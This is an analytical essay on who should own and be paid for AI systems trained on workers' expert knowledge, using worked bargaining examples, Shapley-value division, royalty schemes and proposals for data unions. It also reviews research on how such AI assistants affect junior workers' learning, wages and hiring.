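The AI adds 60 to output under every ownership rule, because it raises the output of each junior's job from 50 to 80. A firm that owns the AI gains 150 compared with having no AI, of which 60 is new output and 90 comes from lower wages.

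Under individual ownership, the veteran gets 60, half of the 120 the firm would lose without him and his record. The firm would have to train the AI on the juniors' records, which would lower the AI's quality from 80 to 40. His job would then produce 40 instead of 100, and each junior's job would produce 50 instead of 80. If a junior left with her record, the AI would still produce 80 in her job, so she can charge nothing.

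Individual ownership therefore leaves the veteran 10 better off than without AI and each junior 25 worse off. If all three workers had a skill of 50 instead, each would earn 5 under individual ownership, the same as if the firm owned the AI, compared with 25 without AI.

Collective ownership works because the workers control the records as well as bargain together. If they formed a union but the firm kept the AI, the firm could use it to run the three empty jobs during a strike, producing 80 in each, or 240 in total. An agreement would add only 20, and the union would get half of that, or 10 for all three workers.

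The union still has to divide the 130. Equal shares would give each worker 43.3, which is less than the veteran earned without AI and much less than the 60 he could get by selling alone. If the union divides the money in proportion to skill, he gets 65 and each junior gets 32.5, so everyone earns more than they would under individual ownership or without AI. The veteran could push for more, since the juniors would get nothing if he sold separately.

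Cullen and colleagues leave such conflicts out of the model but acknowledge that they could be serious when some workers' data is worth much more than others'. Workers may also need persuading to accept collective ownership, which 46 percent of respondents supported in the 2025 survey, compared with 64 or 70 percent for individual ownership (the draft's chart and text differ).

These figures cover only the second period, and first-period pay may adjust. Suppose everyone foresees the AI, nobody can hold back, and money counts equally in both periods. To get the veteran's record, the firm pays him 105 in the first period instead of 50. With his later wage of 10, he earns 115 in total, compared with 100 without AI. The juniors still earn 25 each in the first period and nothing in the second. Firm ownership could therefore leave the veteran better off than he would be without AI, but only if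 he knows the firm's plans when he negotiates his wage.

The model also assumes that the AI doesn't make the veteran more productive, although a real assistant might, and that no worker can move to another employer. Changing either assumption could change the result. If workers could move and a rival offered the veteran 50, he would leave, and this firm would not match the offer, because employing him adds only 20 to what the AI can produce alone.

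### If the veteran retires

Suppose the veteran retires between the two periods and the firm does not replace him. If the firm owns the AI, he has no later pay to protect and so no reason to hold back, like the retiring specialist in the Codifier's Curse example. The juniors still lose everything they would have earned. The table extends the example to a few arrangements that Cullen and colleagues do not cover, since the workers in their model never retire.

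| | Retired veteran | Junior | Junior | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Firm owns the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| Each person owns and licenses their own record | 50 | 0 | 0 | 190 |
| One group controls all three records | 120 shared by all three people | | | 120 |
| Juniors' union controls only the juniors' records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

The veteran can earn 50 from a licence without working, because his record is worth 100 to the firm. He earned the same amount in a period of full-time work before AI. His gain comes out of the firm's share. The juniors are no worse off than if the firm had kept his record without paying him, but they would be better off if he refused to sell.

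How much a retiring expert helps his junior colleagues by keeping his records out of the AI depends on whether the firm already has theirs. If it does, his refusal would raise their pay from nothing to only 5 each, since the AI could still produce 40 in their jobs. If the juniors had withheld their own records, his refusal would be worth the full 25 to each of them. He can therefore do little to protect them on his own once the firm has recorded everyone.

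In the table's last row, the firm keeps the veteran's record and the juniors' union controls only its members' records. Threatening to withdraw those records gives the union no leverage, because one good record is enough to run all three jobs. American law makes this division of control likely, since an employer has no general duty to bargain over people who have retired. The union would need to settle the terms for the veteran's record while he still works there, or persuade him to sign it over to a body that accepts retirees.

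### Marginal contributions and the Shapley value

Whether the money comes from a firm or through a union, someone has to decide how much each contributor gets. In the example, the AI can produce 80 in an empty job. One way to divide this 80 is to pay each person their marginal contribution, which is how much the AI's output would fall without their record. Output would fall to 40 without the veteran's record but stay at 80 if one junior's record were missing, so the veteran would get 40 and each junior would get nothing.

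That leaves 40 unpaid. Either the veteran or a junior could have supplied this part, so the firm can truthfully tell each of them that it doesn't need their record for it. Cullen and colleagues prove that when records are substitutes, their marginal contributions can never add up to more than the records' combined value, and here they add up to only half of it.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, shares out all 80. Imagine that the three people hand over their records one at a time, and credit each with the improvement at that moment. Do this for all six possible orders, then take each person's average:

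- The veteran comes first in two orders and adds 80. In the other four, a junior has already brought the AI to 40, so he adds 40. His average is (2 × 80 + 4 × 40) ÷ 6 = 53.3.
- Each junior comes first in two orders and adds 40. In the other four she adds nothing. Her average is (2 × 40) ÷ 6 = 13.3.

For any number of people *n*, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

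where φᵢ is person *i*'s share, *S* is a group of the other people, |*S*| is its size, and *v* is the value of the AI that a group's records could produce. The sum covers every possible group *S*, including the empty one.

According to *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), the Shapley value meets four conditions. It distributes the whole value, gives equal contributors equal shares, gives nothing to people who add nothing to any group, and adds up consistently across tasks. These conditions are reasonable for a fair division, but they don't determine what the firm owes. Under the Shapley value, the juniors receive 13.3 each for records that make no difference to the finished AI, because their records would have mattered if others had been missing.

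The rules also affect who agrees to take part. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that has a fixed budget and doesn't know what contributing costs each person. People join if the payment exceeds their cost. If the platform pays in proportion to Shapley values, there may be no stable outcome, meaning that whatever everyone decides, somebody would do better by changing their decision. Payment by marginal contribution always allows a stable outcome, as long as no one's cost reaches the whole budget. When each person's cost is small compared with the budget, the platform also gets at least about half of the most value it could have bought if it had known everyone's costs.

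That is a good reason for a platform to prefer marginal payment, but it doesn't show that the payment is fair. In the example, juniors who would lose even a little by contributing would stay out because they would receive nothing. The veteran's marginal contribution would then rise from 40 to 80, since no other record would be available. He would have a strong reason to discourage his colleagues from contributing, even though he produced the same record either way.

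The choice of what to divide can matter more than the choice of formula. The 80 is what the AI produces in one empty job. If all three people stay in their jobs, the AI raises the firm's output by 60. None of that gain would occur without the veteran's record, because an AI trained on the juniors alone produces only 40, so both rules give him the whole 60. A contract that promises experts "a Shapley share" therefore leaves the most important question open unless it also says what the firm will measure.

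An exact calculation is rarely possible because the firm might have to train a model for every possible group of contributors. Three people form eight groups, counting the empty one, but forty support workers form more than a trillion. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* describes a shortcut that averages over 64 random orderings of the contributors. This gives a usable estimate if someone can measure how good each model is, but Kassis's tests showed that such measurement is hard for expert judgement. The formula also leaves out anyone whose record the firm doesn't have, such as the retired fitter who taught the engineer to listen for a rattle.

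### Fees and royalties

A fixed fee avoids these calculations, and developers pay most specialists who train AI this way. It suits an expert who doesn't trust the company to report how often it uses her record. She also gets the money during her lifetime. But she has to name a price before anyone knows what the record is worth, and if it turns out to be valuable, the company keeps all the gain.

A royalty ties an expert's pay to how much the system is used. Suppose an assistant earns an expert $10,000 in its first year, and the amount halves each year after that as her knowledge goes out of date. The payments would approach $20,000 in total. A fee of $15,000 today might still be the better offer if she is 70, or if the company could replace the assistant with a new version and claim that it no longer depends on her. Royalties work best for a system whose use is priced and metered, like Schlumberger's,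 rather than for an assistant inside a repair department, where use is neither priced nor metered.

Royalties can also change how a company treats the people it pays. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like the stock-photography sites Shutterstock and Adobe Stock. Two creators sell work of different quality there, and customers can also pay for images from an AI trained on that work. A creator who leaves takes her training data with her.

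Suppose the weaker creator will leave unless she earns $100 a month. Without royalties, the site has to keep her sales above that level, so it sets the price of creators' work low enough to attract buyers. With royalties, it can pay her the $100 from AI income. It then raises the price of creators' work, her customers move to the AI, and she stays only as a supplier of training data. As the AI improves, the stronger creator also loses sales, until the AI serves the whole market.

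Luo and colleagues find that royalties leave both creators earning more and customers worse off, even though the AI's quality and price are the same with and without them. When the site divides the AI income equally, it can keep a creator whose data contributes little. If it instead weights payments by quality and the creators' data differ in usefulness, her royalty may be too small to keep her.

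An employee differs from the photographer because her employer usually keeps her records when she leaves. It doesn't need to keep her on to have the data, so a royalty wouldn't take away that protection. The result fits a retired consultant better. A company might keep hiring her for advice partly for access to what she knows, then stop once she has licensed a recording. If she wanted to stop working anyway, she gains an income and loses nothing. A 50-year-old consultant might not want to give up her work in exchange for that income.

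### Ajunwa's stake, licence and levy

Ajunwa calls workers' data "captured capital" when firms collect it coercively and use it to automate work and eventually displace workers. She proposes three remedies, none of which requires estimating what each record was worth.

The first proposal, Ajunwa's, treats workers' data as a stake in the firm. This stake gives workers a say in how the firm uses their data, much as some legal scholars think employees and suppliers should have a say in how a company is run. Workers at each firm would elect a data council to bargain over what data the firm collects and how it uses that data. Unlike an industry-wide union, a council could deal with a particular camera or assistant. Ajunwa accepts that council members may have no expertise in AI and may trade long-term interests for immediate pay. Her proposal also makes no specific provision for retirees, who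 would need a vote or a seat to have any influence after they leave.

A stake could also mean shares. Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan (2021) found in *Human Capitalists* that equity made up 36 percent of the total pay of high-skilled workers in US manufacturing in the years just before their study, so paying for skill with part-ownership is already common. With shares, the company would not have to trace income back to each recording, but an expert's payment would also depend on everything else that affects the share price. If an assistant saved one repair department $200,000 a year, the saving would barely affect a large company's share price.

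Ajunwa's second remedy is a licence that workers in the same sector negotiate together. Her example is SAG-AFTRA's January 2024 agreement with the voice company Replica Studios, which set minimum rates for licensed voices and extra pay based on the number of lines used. Voice actors already had a union to negotiate for them, whereas pump engineers might belong to several unions or none. Ajunwa also doubts that the system could work across borders without international unions.

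The third remedy is a guaranteed income for workers whom AI displaces. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, would ask governments to tax companies that plan to automate, and the money would go into an international fund. Of the three remedies, only this one is designed for people who lose their livelihoods whether or not the AI learned from them. In the retirement example, a levy of 50 on the firm would be enough to restore the juniors' 25 each. The veteran would get nothing because he retired and was not displaced.

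Ajunwa admits that political support would be hard to win and that no good national model exists yet. Deciding which companies are planning to automate is also difficult in practice. A firm that replaces three engineers in one month is easy to identify, but one that stops hiring for ten years may never announce a plan.

### Is producing data a kind of work?

Much of the argument for data unions began with internet users rather than employees. Miller's *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts* summarises a 2026 paper by Tae Wan Kim and Nicholas Vincent, who call everyday clicks and searches a "thin form of labor". They complain that technology companies treat data like horse manure, a by-product that someone else can collect for free. They want users to be able to form data unions, withhold their data together in data strikes, and move it to another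 service.

Producing data is harder to count as labour when it takes little or no effort. Someone who scrolls past a photograph, for example, wouldn't expect a wage for it. That hardly weakens the claim of a lawyer who spends twenty hours writing a rubric, but it does weaken a claim for logs of ordinary work. A log takes a support worker no extra effort, so if payment depends on effort, the employer could fairly say that her wage already covers it.

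The comparison with labour works better when it concerns bargaining power. Most people need a wage, while a large employer can usually do without any one of them. When they sign a contract, they also can't foresee everything the employer will ask of them. Because of this imbalance, labour law lets people form unions and strike. Records create a similar imbalance, whether or not producing them feels like work, because the company rarely needs any particular person's data and can keep finding new uses for it.

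This argument favours collective rights over individual ones. A right to sell a record is worth nothing to the juniors, because the firm doesn't need either of their records. The veteran could probably negotiate alone. But most workers, especially those whose corrections overlap with dozens of others', would gain little from an individual right and would likely sign it away.

A data union is a group that bargains over its members' data. It could admit retirees and contractors, whom an ordinary union might be unable to represent, and hold their records on agreed terms. It could also negotiate a standard interview fee, so that a retired engineer wouldn't have to guess what to charge. In the United States, contractors who agree on a common price may face competition-law problems that employees' unions mostly avoid, so the data union's lawyers would have to design it carefully.

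Experts who bargain collectively get their main leverage from threatening to withdraw their records, but this is hard to use after training because withdrawal leaves the trained model unchanged. To keep that leverage, their contract would have to require the firm to switch off or retrain the model when an agreement ends. It would also have to cover nearly everyone with similar skill, because in the example one outside record as good as the veteran's is enough to defeat a strike.

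Ekelhart and colleagues point out that the right protection depends on what the company has built. A clone of one recognisable expert raises questions about identity and privacy that she may want to decide for herself. A system that pools many workers' contributions affects the pay and bargaining power of a whole occupation, so there is more reason to let the workers decide together. Individual and collective choices can conflict when a retiring expert wants her name and methods preserved and her younger colleagues want the recording kept away from the firm. A union would need a rule for such cases, and majority voting would nearly always favour the colleagues.

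### Data from outside the firm

Even a union that every worker joins has little power if the firm can buy a similar AI elsewhere. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) considers the objection that vendors train their models on the whole world's data, so one firm's ten senior workers are "a rounding error against the vendor's corpus". If that is true of their particular skill, the firm doesn't need their permission and has little reason to pay them.

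In the worked example, the union's power falls quickly as vendors' systems improve. Suppose all three workers still work at the firm and own their records together, and a vendor sells a system that produces 20 in each empty job. Ignoring the system's price, the firm can now produce 60 during a strike. That leaves 200 to bargain over, and the workers get 100, the same as they earned without AI. If the vendor's system produces 40, they get 70. If it produces 80, they get 10, the same total as when the firm owns their records.

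Catalini and colleagues offer a way to judge when inside knowledge still matters. In their model, the cost of automating a task is

cost = *H* ÷ [*C* × (*A* + *K*)],

where *H* is how hard the task is to measure, *C* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *K* is private knowledge. Suppose public knowledge about a task is 100 and private knowledge is 20. Withholding the private part raises the cost of automation by a fifth. If public knowledge is only 10, withholding the same private part triples the cost.

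Public sources probably cover general legal drafting better than they cover the operation of a particular steelworks' blast furnace. An expert who has spent thirty years on a machine that only one company makes should therefore have more bargaining power than a better-known expert in a widely documented field. That power may not last, because public knowledge grows and other firms record their own experts.

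*The Capability Transfer* also replies to the objection that a shared model needs practising experts to stay current. If every firm relies on the vendor and stops developing its own experts, the vendor depends on its contractors and on whoever still does the work without AI. This could give practising experts as a group more power in the long run. It does much less for retirees, whose knowledge is ageing, and no single firm has a strong reason to pay for a supply of experts that all firms use.

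Some of the harm also falls on people outside any bargain between a firm and its workers. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), displaced workers spend less, which reduces sales at other firms. A union can make its own employer pay for lost wages, but not for a shopkeeper's lost sales. The paper also finds that bargaining between firms would fail, because they could not sustain an agreement that included all of them. A tax can address this kind of harm more easily than a contract can, which favours something like Ajunwa's levy.

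### Should the employer own it after all?

An employer can reply that all these schemes ignore its part in building the AI. Ekelhart and colleagues note that the organisation funds the infrastructure and carries the obligations to clients. If the assistant gives a customer dangerous advice about a pump, the customer will sue the company, not the retired engineer whose interviews it learned from. The company must also be able to fix the system quickly, without first asking forty workers for permission.

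The model ignores the cost of building the AI, which is the employer's best objection to it. Suppose the system in the first example costs 50 to build. It adds 60 to output, so it is worth building. But under collective ownership, the firm's income rises only from 100 to 130. If the firm has to pay the whole cost, it loses 20, so it won't build the system and the workers won't get their gain of 30.

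Under firm ownership, by contrast, the firm may build a system that costs more than the extra output is worth. Its income rises by 150, so it would build the system even at a cost of 140. Only 60 of that gain comes from extra output, and the other 90 is money that used to go to the workers. An employer's willingness to invest in capturing skill is therefore poor evidence that the investment produces an overall gain.

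Cost-sharing would solve both problems in the example. If the firm and the union subtract the system's cost of 50 before they divide the output, each side gets 105 instead of the 100 it had without AI. The firm would not agree to a system costing 140 on those terms, because both sides would lose. Cost-sharing requires the two sides to bargain before the firm builds the system and to agree on what it cost, and a firm could exaggerate the cost. Still, it answers the employer's objection better than giving the firm everything.

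The employer may not keep the gains. Tholen (2026), in *From human capital to asset ownership*, describes AI as a "productive rentier asset", one that changes how people work while its owner earns money by charging for access. He argues that university-educated workers lose bargaining power when employers can get similar expertise cheaply from a machine, whichever company supplies it. In his account, the gains then tend to go to the owners of the cloud platforms, proprietary models and hardware that everyone else has to use.

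Competition between AI suppliers would make it harder for a supplier to overcharge the pump company, but it would also make the engineer's expertise cheaper to replace. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) likewise finds that AI can narrow differences in skill between workers while moving value towards the owners of scarce assets. In the paper's model, the effect on inequality depends partly on whether AI is proprietary or a widely available commodity, and partly on how much of their gains firms share with workers.

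Tholen's use of "rent" is disputed. Some Marxist economists reserve the word for profits that stay above average because rivals can't enter the market, and they doubt that even the leading technology firms earn such profits. Others think he is describing capitalism, in which owners have always earned money from assets that other people work with. Tholen answers that his argument is about how AI's owners earn their income and doesn't depend on their profits being unusually high. That is a fair answer regarding workers' bargaining power, but his claim that the gains flow to the suppliers does depend on how much they can charge.

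In the worked example, firm ownership leaves the firm 150 better off than it was without AI. If the firm can't move the trained system off one supplier's platform, that supplier could raise its price enough to take nearly all of the 150. The firm would then gain almost nothing, despite having cut its workers' pay from 100 to 10.

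## What happens to the workers who come after?

The two juniors in the last section's example lose their pay but never learn anything, because the model fixes each worker's skill at the start. Real juniors do learn, often from the people whose skill a company might want to capture. An assistant built on a veteran's judgement could teach them faster. It could also lower the pay for experience, if a beginner using it can do what used to take years to learn, or remove the junior jobs in which people gain experience. All three effects can occur in the same workplace. The evidence that people learn from captured skill is much better than the evidence on pay or jobs.

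### An assistant trained on the best support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines, answering small businesses' technical questions by chat. A supplier had built an assistant on GPT-3, an early large language model, and trained it further on the agents' past chats. The training data included each chat's outcome and whether the company rated the agent as a top performer. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore it, and on average followed 38 percent of its suggestions.

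The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each agent needed a three-hour training session, and only two people ran the sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how much each agent's output changed with how much it changed over the same months among agents who didn't have the assistant. Managers chose who went first, which might have biased the comparison, but 22 agents whom the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot improved by a similar amount.

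Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that agents with the AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, up from about 2 to 2.3, and customers were as satisfied as before. The gains went mostly to less skilled and less experienced agents, who resolved 30 percent more. Agents with the assistant and two months of experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months of experience.

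The best agents gained a little speed, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also suggests that AI can disrupt top performers' workflows. One explanation is that the suggestions were based on the best agents' own habits, and these agents accepted adequate replies when they would once have written better ones. They also followed more suggestions over time. Since their chats supply the examples for later versions, the assistant could weaken the skill it learns from well before anyone retires.

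Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether agents had learned from the assistant by looking at their speed during technical faults that cut off its suggestions for minutes or hours. Agents who had used the assistant for only a month were hardly faster during these outages than before they got it, but after three months they were faster. The improvement came from agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, and those who had mostly ignored them showed none. This is decent evidence that some agents had learned. But outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and the measure was chat length, which doesn't show whether the customer's problem got solved.

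This study comes closer than any other to measuring what captured skill does for later workers. Some of the gain had other causes, because GPT-3 already wrote fluent English and the links to manuals would have helped anyone. The best sign that skill was passing between agents is that weaker and stronger agents' chats became more alike, with their similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The top performers were also current employees, so the study doesn't show how long the assistant would have stayed useful after they left.

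### Does experience still pay?

A company that used to pay extra for six months' experience has less reason to do so if a worker with two months' experience and an AI assistant can do the job as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no pay records. Managers told them that performance bonuses, usually 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay, might have risen because workers were hitting their targets more easily. They also said that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people hit them. The economists roughly estimated that the company they studied could have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer working hours.

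Pay can also go up when a machine takes over part of a job. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that seemed equally likely to be replaced by computers forty years ago. Accounting clerks' wages have since risen by 39 percent, while their numbers have fallen by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13 percent, while their numbers have risen by 175 percent.

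Autor and Thompson argue that software took over the easy parts of the accounting clerk's job, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so it paid better. Software took over the hard parts of the inventory clerk's job, including tracking and pricing, and almost anyone could do the counting and stocking that was left. Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, Autor and Thompson found that wages rose by 18 percent when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, and fell when it dropped.

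For captured skill, this suggests that the effect on later workers depends largely on which part of a job the assistant takes over. A tool that holds a retiring engineer's judgement about failing pumps takes over the hardest part, so more people could do the rest and it would probably pay less. That is bad for a technician who has already spent ten years learning to diagnose pumps, but it may be good for someone who could never have entered the trade otherwise. Daikin's system, by contrast, is meant to reduce the number of queries its veterans get from the field. If it handles the easy ones, more of the veterans' remaining work will require their expertise.

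The same AI tool can affect senior and junior workers in an occupation differently. In Autor and Thompson's example, AI takes over routine coding from senior software engineers, who can then concentrate on design. For junior engineers, it takes over the expert part of the job, because writing working code was the skill that got them hired.

The wage figures need some caution here, because Autor and Thompson measured expertise by how specialised the words in a task's description are. This measure works for reconciling accounts but is probably least reliable for tacit skill. A nurse may be able to say only that a patient "looks different", and a task described in such plain words would count as requiring little expertise.

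### Ide's model of learning on the job

Junior jobs matter for more than their wages if people also learn in them. In Ide's model, everyone works first as a novice and then as an expert. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and, by working beside her, become as skilled as she is. Because they can't borrow to pay for this training, they compete to work for the best experts by accepting lower wages, but they can't offer to work for less than zero.

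Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each project takes one expert and four novices. Only the 25 best experts run projects, so they train all the novices. Then machines take over half of the novices' tasks, and a project needs only two novices, so 50 experts can run projects. Output rises immediately and all 100 novices still have jobs, but half of them are learning from experts ranked 26th to 50th. When those novices become experts, they know less than they would have, and so do the people they train.

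In the long run, output in the model grows in each generation by

growth = *n*^θ − 1,

where *n* is the number of novices per working expert and θ measures how far the very best experts stand out from the rest. If θ is 0.5, four novices per expert means that output doubles every generation. With two novices, it grows by 41 percent.

Novices left with weaker mentors would lose a lot over their careers, so in principle they could offer the best experts something in return for keeping them on. But all they had to offer was routine labour, which automation has made less useful. The best experts therefore have no reason to take the novices' lost training into account.

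In the same model, AI helps if more novices end up working with the best experts. If it saves a top expert enough supervision time to run three projects at once, with two novices on each, she trains six people instead of four. Technology that creates new work for novices also speeds up learning. Automating tasks that teach nothing could be harmless, as long as novices keep the tasks they learn from. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than these cases, but that evidence is preliminary.

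How large might the damage be? An earlier draft of Ide's paper has a rough calculation, which Ide says is neither a formal calibration nor a forecast. If AI automates a fraction *a* of novices' tasks, annual growth falls by

100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *a* · *x*^(1/θ))^(θ/*T*)] percentage points.

Here *g* is growth before AI (2 percent a year), *x* is the share of growth that comes from spreading existing knowledge (65 percent), θ is 0.5, and *T* is the 20 years a person spends as a novice. The draft combines this with other economists' estimates of the immediate gain from AI, starting in 2035.

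| | Cautious case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' tasks automated | 5% | 30% |
| Immediate gain in output | 0.71% | 7% |
| Loss of annual growth | 0.05 points | 0.35 points |
| Immediate gain used up by | 2050 | 2055 |
| Output in 2100, compared with no AI | 2.7% lower | 14.2% lower |
| Lasting loss if junior work recovers after 20 years | 0.36% | 0.01% |

Most of the long-run damage depends on junior work never recovering, as the last row shows. The 65 percent figure is also weakly supported. Ide took the midpoint of two estimates of how much growth comes from technology spreading between countries, then doubled it, assuming that spread within a country matters equally. Neither estimate was about apprentices. The calculation also leaves out any growth AI might add by producing new ideas. It is useful for showing that a small annual loss can eventually exceed a large one-off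 gain, but its dates are unreliable.

The machines in this part of the model do routine work, whereas a company that interviews its veterans is capturing the expert's part of the work. The earlier draft also covers this case, with an AI "co-pilot" that raises any weaker expert to its own level. Novices who work for such an expert learn only what she knows, plus the habit of asking the co-pilot. They also have less reason to learn, because they expect to have a co-pilot later. In the worst case, human skill declines and output settles at the co-pilot's level. Once skill has declined, having the co-pilot is better than not having it, but some economies would have kept growing if they had never had one.

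This result relies on the assumption that nobody can learn from the co-pilot itself. The support agents who were faster during outages are evidence against this, at least for skills that people can pick up by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. The assumption is more plausible for an assistant that names the faulty part without giving a reason.

### The Missing Junior Loop

Catalini and colleagues worry about the same pipeline for a different reason. They expect machines to do most of the work while people check it, but people learn to check work by first doing a lot of it. Companies that automate entry-level tasks therefore lose experienced checkers over time without training replacements, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the Missing Junior Loop. At the same time, the Codifier's Curse leads the remaining experts to turn their own judgement into training data.

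In the Junior Loop, novices lose practice, which a good simulator might replace, and Catalini and colleagues put a lot of hope in simulated practice. In Ide's model, novices lose contact with the best experts, and a simulator can make up for that only if it contains what those experts know. A company that recorded hundreds of real faults handled by a retiring engineer could use them to build such a simulator, but it could also decide that it no longer needs trainees.

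Autor and Thompson are less worried about the loss of junior jobs. They note that medical residencies, trade apprenticeships and flight simulators already let people gain experience outside an ordinary job, and they expect more such arrangements if AI removes entry-level jobs in other occupations. They argue that these can thrive when experts are valuable enough. Ide would answer that high value isn't enough, because novices can't borrow against the expertise they would gain. Medical residencies exist partly because governments help pay for them, and nobody has yet offered to fund similar training for pump engineers.

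### What the hiring data show

In June 2026, Ide counted five studies, the newest by Atkinson and Yamco (2026), that suggest junior workers have done worse than others in occupations more exposed to AI. In one of them, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the American payroll company ADP. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that junior employment declined at firms that adopted generative AI relative to firms that didn't, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people.

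Other researchers have found smaller or mixed effects. Ide reports that Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) documented widespread chatbot use and a good deal of reorganised work in Denmark, but little measurable effect on earnings. De Souza (2025) found that AI in Brazil seemed to displace young workers in administrative jobs and help them in production jobs. Some American studies of broader groups of workers found no clear change in employment. The payroll researchers reply, reasonably, that such data are too coarse to show a drop confined to young people in a few occupations. That also means any effect has been narrow so far.

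None of these studies separates AI built on experts' captured skill from other uses of AI. They classify occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, or firms by whether they have adopted it. A law firm that gives its partners a general chatbot counts the same as one that spent a year interviewing a retiring partner to capture their skill for AI.

The business cycle could also explain some of the decline in young workers' employment. Just before the decline began, interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. The payroll study compares workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's workers equally, but not of one that makes firms cut junior programmers first, as they might in any downturn.

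Ide's model is about who trains juniors, but nobody has followed the displaced ones to see who trains them now. Ide cites anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. If that is common, total employment would look healthy while the quality of training fell. A company with several sites could produce better evidence by introducing an assistant built on its veterans' skill at some sites before others, then tracking how many juniors each site hires and whom they work with.

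### Do people keep a skill that AI helps with?

Outside customer support, some of the evidence on learning is worse. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it. A second version gave hints that teachers had helped design instead of the answer. Students who used it did even better in practice, and the harm to exam scores largely disappeared.

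Adults can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. They also didn't finish significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code.

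People who already have a skill may also lose it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors weren't assigned to AI at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop. If it explains even half, the people best placed to notice an AI assistant's mistakes were getting worse at noticing them within months.

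These results are more consistent with the outage findings than they seem. A support agent who sends a suggested question immediately sees how the customer answers and can ask it unprompted next time, whereas a programmer who pastes in working code sees only that it works. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite another experiment in which students learned more from AI answers if they had first attempted the problem themselves. An apprentice could likewise diagnose the pump before seeing the diagnosis from the retired engineer's assistant. This would take longer, and a manager who needs the pump fixed might not allow the extra time.

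### Apprenticeships with captured skill

Tutor CoPilot, a tool for people who tutor schoolchildren online, is an example of what a company could deliberately build for beginners. Its designers asked experienced teachers to talk through how they respond to a pupil's mistake, much as a 1980s knowledge engineer would have, and used their answers to guide a language model. Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it in a randomised trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The tool encouraged tutors to ask guiding questions instead of giving answers. The trial measured what pupils learned while their tutors had the tool, so it doesn't show whether the tutors would have kept the skill without it.

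Manual skill is harder to teach this way. Fazlollahi and colleagues (2022) had 70 medical students practise a simulated brain-tumour operation. Students who received automated feedback, based on how experts and novices had moved their instruments, scored higher on the system's measure of expertise than students taught remotely by a human expert. A follow-up analysis found that the automated-feedback group had also become slower and removed less of the tumour in the time allowed. The feedback had improved some parts of their skill at the expense of others, which an instructor standing beside them would probably have noticed.

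Human mentors still seem hard to replace. Ide cites research at a large company whose offices closed and later reopened. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Kawasaki's tutoring program and Mitsubishi's welding system might offer some of that feedback after the experts leave, but both companies' figures for faster training are forecasts.

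### What could later workers claim?

When a company records a retiring engineer in 2026, someone who will apply for her first engineering job in 2031 has no say. Neither the retiring engineer nor the company has much reason to bring up her interests, and even a union that bargains over the recording represents the people who work there now. No surviving account of the Campbell's Soup case states whether the company had apprentices waiting to learn from Aldo Cimino.

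Later workers have a weak claim to a share of the money from the recording, because they contributed nothing to it. They also can't reasonably demand that a skill stay scarce so that it pays well once they learn it. An engineer who writes an excellent textbook lowers the value of knowing what is in it, and nobody thinks future engineers should have been able to stop her.

People who study a textbook can become engineers, whereas people who follow an AI assistant's instructions may not. Later workers therefore have a strong claim to the chance to learn. A retiring engineer who can diagnose a pump by its rattle has that skill because somebody hired her when she was of little use and a fitter taught her what to listen for. A company that captures her skill and then stops taking trainees keeps the benefit of her training while denying others the same chance. It may still have good reasons to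 stop. If no one will need to diagnose pumps in 2040, training people to do it would do them little good.

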